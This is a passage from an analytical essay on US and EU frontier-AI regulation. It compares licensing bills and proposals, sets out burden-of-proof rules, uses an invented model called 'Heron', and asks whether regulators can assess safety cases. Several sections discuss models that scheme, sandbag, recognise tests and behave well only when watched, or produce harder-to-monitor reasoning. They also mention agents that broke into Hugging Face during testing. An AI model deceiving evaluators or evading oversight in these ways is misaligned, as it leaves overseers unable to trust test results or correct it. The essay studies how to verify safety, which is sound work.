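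*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes requirements that become stricter in stages. At first, a company would only have to notify the government before a very large training run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, which might be a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it may need approval to begin. If regulators "cannot be assured" that the risks are low enough, the run should not go ahead. Regulators would also review the model's test results before release, and if they found them unconvincing, they could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. To enforce these rules, Belfield would deny large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight.

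Requiring approval before training would cover dangers that arise during testing, and EU law may miss these. But the developer would have to make a safety case for a model that does not exist yet, and Belfield accepts that people often learn what a system can do only after training it. Most of the safety case would therefore have to be about containment: how the company protects the weights, when it will stop to test, and which results would end the run.

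The campaign group ControlAI wants a licensing regime for the most powerful AI. Requiring a licence settles who decides and when, but not what the developer has to prove. A regulator could license every company with good security, or only those that meet a risk limit such as 1 in 100,000.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, objects that a single licensing body would concentrate too much power. Officials who can refuse a release can also favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that this worry is reasonable. It also weakens the case against a statute, because the Commerce Department stopped the model without a licensing law, published standard or prior hearing. A law with a stated criterion and a right of appeal would give officials less discretion than they had in June 2026. It would not remove the problem, since someone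 would still have to judge the evidence, and a vague criterion can hide favouritism.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body that would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. The voluntary period would let the body discover which tests work before anyone has to pass them, and would give companies that joined early a chance to shape the standard. Someone would still have to decide when it became compulsory.

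The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If developers only have to submit their models, and don't have to pass the test, the burden of proof would not be on them, and an inconclusive result would not block release.

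### A licensed verifier and a government that has to prove danger

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger companies.

| Developer (revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months) | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Any developer of a covered model | Publish a transparency report by release; report critical safety incidents |
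| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent | Also publish and follow a framework, and hire a yearly auditor to check compliance |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the company reduces risk enough |

The requirements in the first two rows resemble those in the state laws, except that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The third row goes further because the verifier has to apply an acceptance criterion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines mitigation as adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

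On the simplest reading, a model meets this criterion when

B > p × L

where B is the value of its benefits over a year, p is the chance that it causes a catastrophe in that year, and L is the cost of the catastrophe. If the benefits are worth $2 billion and the catastrophe would cost $50 billion, a chance of up to 4% is acceptable. If it would cost $5 trillion, the limit falls to 1 in 2,500. Both limits are far looser than 1 in 100,000, and they loosen further as a model becomes more useful. The definition also does not ask whether another safeguard would be cheap, as the British "reasonably practicable" test does. A developer whose benefits already outweighed the risk could leave out a safeguard that cost almost nothing.

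The bill does put a burden of proof on the verifier. To get a licence, the verifier must satisfy the Under Secretary that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the criterion. It can lose the licence if one of those models falls short, unless it demonstrates that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier with doubts about a model therefore has a strong reason to put them in writing.

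The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes no ban on releasing a model while the verifier's assessment is unfinished or unfavourable. If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The Secretary can issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination. A 90-day final order requires a written finding, and renewing it requires a new finding. Each order must set out the conditions for lifting it, which Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not do publicly. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order can cost $10 million a day.

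Supporters present the verifiers as an answer to Ball's worry about a single powerful body. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, stresses that competing organisations could improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that Commerce would set the licensing criteria and otherwise step in only when a risk was imminent. But competition can also reward leniency, since the developer chooses which verifier to hire, and one office would still license them all. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to set up that office, although the office would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks, verifiers and modified models.

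Ball has also argued, with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, that the law should regulate the companies that build frontier AI rather than individual models. A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute, and some risks come from how a company works. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, because the verifier assesses a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards as a whole. British nuclear inspectors also examine the organisation, but they require a safety case for the particular reactor as well. A well-run company can still build a model that nobody understands, so an assessment of the company cannot replace a safety case for the model.

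### Amodei's aircraft and Anthropic's bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, proposes legislation covering companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

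At least every six months, the company would publish a risk report estimating the danger that remains after its safeguards. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted report, access to the most capable models and answers to its questions, and would say in a published review whether it disagrees with the company's estimates. The report and the review come close to a safety case with a published rebuttal. However, the evaluator reviews the latest risk report, so the company could release a new model between reports without waiting for a verdict on it.

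The framework offers several options for blocking unsafe models. In one, a government agency could act on any of four violations:

1. The company has not completed the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

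The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To limit officials' power, the framework suggests they might have to sue for these remedies and might not be allowed to rely on their own assessment of the risk.

In an essay accompanying the framework, Dario Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation" and compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Quartz. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes his plan as testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the government able to block or reverse releases that fail. These industries have different rules. An aircraft maker has to show the FAA that its design meets published standards before an airliner carries passengers, and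 a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. An American car maker certifies its own cars against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall later.

The draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress in October is much closer to the rules for cars. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a report by Politico, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that Commerce would then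 have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, because it could not stop the model on its own.

On these accounts, the draft keeps only part of the June framework:

- A missing report or an unqualified evaluator could no longer justify blocking a release, although it might still lead to other penalties.
- "Significant" risk has become "imminent" risk. Help with a biological weapon might take a year to lead to an attack, and a judge might not call that imminent.
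- Automated AI research has dropped off the list of dangers that can justify a block.
- Federal law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and that Congress should override them only with a regime at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures. The draft is consistent with that position only if it meets that standard. Requiring the government to win a lawsuit before it can block anything is one of the framework's options, but it is hard to call it the strongest.

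The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* raises a conflict of interest, since Anthropic wrote a draft that it would have to obey. The draft would also have helped Anthropic in June, because it would bar every federal department except Commerce from suspending a model and would require Commerce to go to a judge first. The reply is that a company can write a sensible rule for self-interested reasons, and after the Fable episode any developer would want an impartial judge and a stated threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

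Legislators can also write stricter rules, as Obernolte and Trahan did. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law.

OpenAI's proposal, from early June, is weaker than Anthropic's on this point. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it includes an outside evaluator that cannot block a release. If an evaluator's doubts have no legal effect, the developer decides what to do about them, as it does now. The institute adds that policymakers would have to build much of what the proposal needs to work.

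### One inconclusive evaluation under three proposals

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that is good at cyberattacks, is large enough for all of these rules to apply. Outside evaluators have tested Heron with its safeguards on, and they estimate that the chance it enables a cyberattack costing $50 billion within a year is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 500. They cannot narrow the range because nobody knows how well tests on a simulated power company predict attacks on a real one. Heron's benefits are worth $2 billion a year.

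| Proposal | What someone has to show | Does the release go ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Affirmative safety*, with its example limit for cyberattacks | The developer: that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Commerce Secretary: that Heron presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, unless the Secretary issues a temporary order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department, to a judge: a foreseeable, imminent risk above the bill's thresholds | Yes |

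Under *Affirmative safety*, the bottom of the range is a tenth of the limit, but the top is 200 times the limit, so the developer has not shown that Heron is safe enough. It must hold the model back, add safeguards or find better evidence. It could also change the scope of its case, for example by offering Heron only to vetted security teams.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier could reasonably approve of Heron. Even at a risk of 1 in 500, the expected damage is $100 million a year, well below the benefits. If a successful attack would instead cost $5 trillion, the expected damage would range from $5 million to $10 billion a year, and the verifier could not say whether the benefits outweighed the risk. Heron would still go on sale unless the Secretary intervened. A cautious Secretary might issue a provisional order and use the 45 days for more tests. If the results were no clearer, the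 developer would argue at the hearing that the evidence fitted a one-in-a-million risk just as well as a serious one. Since the Secretary would have to justify the order, the developer would probably win.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who could not reach a conclusion would have no imminent risk to report, and Commerce would have little evidence to show a judge. The June framework differs slightly. If the evaluators could not reach a conclusion because the developer had given them only a week, that would be a violation, and the agency could seek a ban on further releases. If they had all the time and access they wanted and still could not tell, there would be no violation. This gives developers good reason to cooperate with evaluators, but no reason to fund the research that would resolve the uncertainty.

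Evaluators are rarely certain about a capable model, so a regulator that refused approval whenever there was doubt might never approve one. This is a serious argument for the framework's approach. But a rule that approves release when there is doubt lets a developer release a model because the science of testing it is poor, and that science is likely to be poorest for models with new abilities.

### Is mandatory approval worth the delay?

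The case against mandatory approval is strongest when the possible harm is limited. Each month of delay in releasing Heron loses about $167 million in benefits. If the worst attack would cause $50 billion in damage, the expected damage over a whole year is at most $100 million, so even one month's delay costs more than it could save. If the worst attack would cause $5 trillion in damage, the expected damage could be as high as $10 billion, and several months of further testing would be worth the cost if they could settle the matter.

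This comparison suggests requiring approval only for risks with a very large worst case, such as engineered pandemics and loss of control. It also overstates the harm from waiting, since a partial release is usually possible. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while restricting its most powerful cyber functions, and a regulator could approve a similarly limited release. But a delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped doctors or defended a hospital's network.

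Delay also depends on how often developers need permission. Belfield expected only a few companies to train frontier models, once or twice a year each, so compliance would be a small fraction of their costs. That expectation no longer fits the industry well, because in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. A regulator that took three months over each version would always be reviewing an outdated model. It could ask for a new case only when a model changes materially, as the offshore regulator does, but someone would have to judge which changes are material.

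Another objection is that approval entrenches the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers and evaluators. The bills address this by exempting smaller developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that had spent less than $1 billion would have to publish reports but would not need an auditor or a verifier. However, a small company could build an equally dangerous model for less money. For this reason, Anthropic's framework suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually be needed. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If training became ten times cheaper, dangerous models could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it.

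President Trump has made the economic objection more bluntly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him as predicting that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". John Thune, the Republican Senate leader at the time, replied in effect that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without giving up the lead in AI.

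### What could pass after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They take over in January 2027. Trump has suggested that existing powers are enough, so he may veto a new law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes. Bills that have not passed by January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

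Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also make companies disclose recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI with people playing only a small part, and have it audited. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. A state could then, in principle, require developers to prove a model is safe before releasing it, even if Congress did not. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

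In September, Senate negotiators were considering a different split of the burden of proof. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters report, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Developers would therefore have to produce an argument on request. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

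Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Among systems that companies offer to others, the bill covers only those that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new model would not be covered on the day of its release. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu wants it to pass before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January, and he is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing.

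The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go beyond requiring proof of safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured systems, which some current models can arguably do. A developer could not use a safety case to get permission to release such a model, because the bill would ban the release whatever the evidence showed.

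## Could a regulator judge a safety case for a frontier model?

A regulator could already check whether a safety case for a frontier model is logically sound, but it often couldn't check whether the evidence holds for the model in real use. How much this matters depends on whether the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model is aligned, meaning here that it would not try to cause the harm in question. The evidence is strongest for capability claims and weakest for alignment claims, which safety cases for the most capable models increasingly need.

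### Claims that the model lacks the capability

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats inability as a core safety argument, because a model that cannot help with an attack does not need extra safeguards against it. The evidence for inability is that the model fails a set of dangerous tasks.

Google DeepMind made this kind of argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that nobody had shown the case to be logically sound and that some of its defeaters (reasons why the evidence might not support a claim) remained unresolved. The company had found some defeaters itself and called them important, but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed the company had accepted the remaining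 risk, and objected that nobody can do so while defeaters remain unresolved.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) rebuilds the safety case to rely mainly on control measures and other safeguards. It finds that many objections would defeat an argument based only on the system's inability to cause harm, and argues that there are strong reasons to remove that argument altogether. For example, an AI system might use strategies no person would, so comparing it with human performance could understate the risk.

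The hardest premise for an assessor to verify would be that the testers drew out everything the model can do. The success rate of Heron, the invented model, rose from 6% to 9% when outsiders tested it with better tools, and a third team might reach 15%. An assessor can hire that third team, so the premise is at least easy to challenge, and it becomes more credible each time a good team fails to disprove it.

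A bigger problem is that the claim is often false for the strongest models. OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-6 Astra crossed the company's critical cyber threshold, and LLMs from mid-2025 already made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems.

### Claims that safeguards stop misuse

A developer that cannot claim its model lacks dangerous capabilities can offer evidence about its safeguards, such as how long specialists attacked them, what the attackers achieved, and how quickly the company fixes new weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. The developer has to notice a growing risk and reduce it before it passes the threshold. The paper assumes a reaction time of one month, an arbitrary placeholder for the period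 a real developer could justify.

A regulator could test part of this by giving the developer a newly discovered technique and timing the fix. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was an accidental trial of this kind. Within 18 days, Anthropic had a classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. But Amazon had reported the technique, which a criminal would not have done. If criminals had used it for six weeks before anyone noticed, it would have been usable for 60 days even with an 18-day fix, about twice the month in the sketch.

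The hardest premise to verify is that the developer would notice misuse, because its records include only the misuse it detected. A clean record could therefore come from a safe model or from poor monitoring. An assessor could stage misuse and count how much of it the developer catches, but would still have to assume that real attackers behave like the testers.

### Claims that the model is aligned

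Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument whose top goal is that the system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: biological and similar weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing while pursuing other aims. For each, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various models, so the sketch shows how a developer could organise an alignment argument, but not whether any particular model would pass.

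Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that a developer might use as evidence. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it acts, cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. A regulator would want to know what the 1% is a percentage of. If it applied to ordinary work, an agent could scheme up to 10,000 times in a million tasks. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, because researchers usually design such tests to tempt the model. But a low test rate could also mean that the model has learned to recognise tests.

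A large test can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested, which OpenAI's training guidelines already call for tracking. If a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000). If the model recognised 900 of them and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all of them, the results give no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

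To discount the right tests, the assessor has to know which ones the model recognised as tests. One way to find out is to read its reasoning trace, the text that many models write while working through a problem. Traces may become harder to read. Feakins and colleagues advise managers to consider, before building a new architecture, the risk that it will perform better but reason less legibly. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked in November 2026 for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Without the reasoning trace, assessors will find it much harder to verify the premise that the model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is testing it.

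### How confident could anyone be in the whole argument?

The four premises of the earlier biological sketch concern the coverage of the tests, the novices' performance, the elicitation of everything the model can do, and the step from computer to laboratory.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in each premise. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one says nothing about the others, the chance that all four are true is

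0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Four strong premises leave about a one in three chance that the argument fails somewhere. If it does, the model might still be harmless for a reason nobody wrote down, but the developer would not have shown that it is.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the researchers were poor at prompting the model, the premises about elicitation and performance would probably both be wrong. The chance that the argument holds would be 90% if all four premises were always true or false together, and 60% (1 − 4 × 0.1) if no two could be false at once. The four judgements are therefore consistent with any figure from 60% to 90%.

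The assumption matters even more when a developer offers a second argument as a backup. If two independent arguments are each 66% likely to hold, the chance that at least one holds is about 88%. If both instead rely on the premise that the model did not deliberately underperform in tests, and the assessor is 90% confident in that premise, the chance falls to about 83%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same premise can never raise it above 90%.

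All these figures depend on where the 90% comes from. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied an existing assurance method, Assurance 2.0, to a cyber inability argument. They found confidence hard to quantify, although producing estimates can improve the safety case. They also propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts usually make separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. In their version, language models replace all the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, because models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

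Numbers can also make a weak argument look careful. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create "an illusion of rigor". It recommends recording the reasoning behind each defeater, especially any that are dismissed, so that reviewers can check it. The rebuilt Google DeepMind case has an open defeater of this kind, because nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target in its top claim.

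The reviewers of the original case suggest a procedure that does not need precise numbers and that a regulator could adopt now. They think it is most useful to assess confidence in a case after someone has shown that it is logically sound and resolved its defeaters (reasons it might be wrong). Reviewers should ask the developer which parts are weakest, but ideally form their own view before reading the answer.

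### Do safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast?

Feakins and colleagues object that current safety case sketches mostly justify a finished model by the developer's failure to find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument for its safety.

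This objection is particularly strong for alignment, because a model that recognises a test can affect the result but can't easily change the record of how its developer trained it. However, engineers can calculate much of an engine's behaviour from its design, and nobody can yet calculate from a model's design whether it will deceive people. Records of careful training would strengthen an alignment argument but not replace tests.

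Feakins and colleagues also answer two criticisms of safety cases. Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms describe safety cases done badly, since good ones require evidence throughout a system's life. That is a fair defence of the method, but Greenblatt's concern becomes more serious if a law makes release depend on the safety case, because the company then has a reason to look for evidence that will win approval.

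Ziosi and colleagues ask whether safety cases are the right approach at all, and leave the question open for developers, safety engineers, standards bodies and regulators. Engineers designed safety cases for mature technical systems, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. For example, there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. Safety cases also cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe consequences.

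Buhl and colleagues think safety cases will stay useful as AI changes, because developers can choose whatever methods suit each system. A flexible format copes well with new tests and safeguards but not with hazards that nobody has thought of, so both views could be right. The rebuilt Google DeepMind case includes a doubt of this kind. If employees keep using AI agents, their behaviour may change in ways nobody can foresee, and more evidence or better arguments before release would not settle this. A regulator could limit the damage by approving a model for a short period and watching what happens.

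### If no argument can pass, is the condition a ban?

Suppose a law required a regulator to accept a safety case before a model could be released. If the model was so capable that its developer had to argue that it was aligned, a strict regulator would reject the case, because nobody can yet verify how the model behaves when it believes it isn't being tested. The requirement would in practice ban such models. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with more dangerous capabilities.

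A lenient regulator would accept good test results and a plausible explanation. The law would then produce paperwork and might make people trust the model more than the evidence justified. Britain's Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but one still caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

One solution is to require more confidence as models become more dangerous. The table uses the risk limit of 1 in 100,000 from *Affirmative safety*, applied per model per year, and assumes there is no risk if the argument is right.

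| Yearly chance of a catastrophe if the argument is wrong | Confidence the regulator needs in the argument |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% |

An argument that an assessor believes with only 66% confidence would meet the limit if the chance of catastrophe, should the argument be wrong, is less than about 1 in 34,000. A fairly weak model could therefore pass with a modest argument. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies now respond to capability thresholds differently, some by stopping development and others by adding safeguards, and they often leave out safety margins. A table like this would give companies a common scale, much as the US aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for the whole industry.

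However, the numbers in the first column would be guesses, partly based on tests that a model may recognise. The strongest models would also still be banned until the evidence improved. But a wrong argument about those models would do the most harm, so banning only them is easier to defend than banning all frontier AI.

A regulator could also approve less than the developer asked for, such as three months of access for vetted users. This reduces the harm if the argument is wrong, so weaker evidence is enough. If limiting Heron to vetted security teams cut the chance of a catastrophe when the argument is wrong from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the required confidence in the argument would fall from 99.9% to 99%. The trial period would also show how quickly the developer notices real misuse.

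Staged approval works less well against a model that might act on its own, because vetting users does not restrain the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so approval for that kind of risk would have to start before internal use, with something like the hold points for British reactors. Staged approval also can't work once a developer has published a model's weights.

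The third option is to state in advance what evidence would pass. These conditions are invented, though the last one adapts the deception test from *Affirmative safety*:

| Claim | Evidence that would pass |
| --- | --- |
| The model lacks the capability | Two outside teams, each with 20 business days and the safeguards off, both stay under a 5% success rate |
| Safeguards stop misuse | The developer detects and blocks fake misuse within seven days in each of ten unannounced exercises |
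| The model is aligned | Outsiders train 59 models to deceive and mix them with honest ones. The developer's method finds all 59 and wrongly accuses none, then finds no sign of deception in the real model |

The number 59 comes from the same kind of statistics as before. A method that finds 20 out of 20 deceptive models could still miss up to 14% of them (at 95% confidence), while 59 out of 59 brings that down to 5%. Suppose the regulator initially thought there was a 10% chance that the real model was deceptive. If the method misses 5% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%:

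(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.006

The regulator would then be about 99.4% confident, which meets the requirement in the middle row of the first table but not the one in the last row. That confidence is justified only if the deceptive models that outsiders build resemble one that became deceptive in ordinary training. Nobody can check that yet, so an honest regulator would use a lower figure.

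Publishing the conditions also addresses the complaint that critics can reject any safety case a developer offers. Critics would have to object to the conditions before seeing the results, and a regulator that refused a model meeting the conditions would have to explain publicly what had changed. If experts could not agree on any condition for alignment, the legislature would know that it was voting for a ban, at least for now, and could debate it on that basis.

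Buhl and colleagues warn that very specific commitments may not suit future systems that people understand poorly. The regulator could therefore set conditions separately for each application, after seeing the developer's plans but before testing starts. It could publish the pass mark but keep the test questions secret, so the developer could not train its model on them.

### Who would do the judging?

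The Code's drafters supported a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole AI Act, in the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. By June 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays. That is about 40% of what the drafters wanted. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

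A rough calculation supports the drafters' number. Suppose ten companies each release four models a year, and the office tests every model for the Code's four main risks. If five people spend 20 working days on each risk for each model, testing takes 16,000 person-days a year (40 × 4 × 5 × 20). At 220 working days per person, the office would need about 73 people for testing, plus staff to read Model Reports and investigate incidents. It would need fewer people if it exempted models that closely resemble earlier ones, and more if companies released models faster.

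The office also needs the right specialists. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so they are better equipped to judge claims about Heron than claims about pathogens or deception. The drafters complained that nobody at the office was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI, and proposed a dedicated unit for it. They also cited the example of Britain's AISI, which uses headhunters, hires quickly and pays unusually well for government.

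The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as Lead Scientific Adviser. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had earlier reported that the adviser's post was still vacant after its application deadline. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

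These resources could make the Commission less dependent on what developers tell it. In November, civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

The United States has less capacity for this. The government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently become involved and that staff had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. The centre might therefore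 find it hard to refuse a company that the White House favoured, or to approve one that it disliked. AISI has more money, but no legal power to demand a safety case.

Private evaluators could do some of the testing, as the EU Code already requires. But they often depend on developers for access and payment, so a regulator would still need enough experts to notice when an evaluator had demanded too little of a developer.

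Reading a safety case takes far fewer people than repeating its tests. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found serious gaps by examining the argument, and an office of 40 could return a similar case with a list of questions. The office would need many more people once developers learned to write cases without obvious gaps, because it would then have to check whether the evidence was true.
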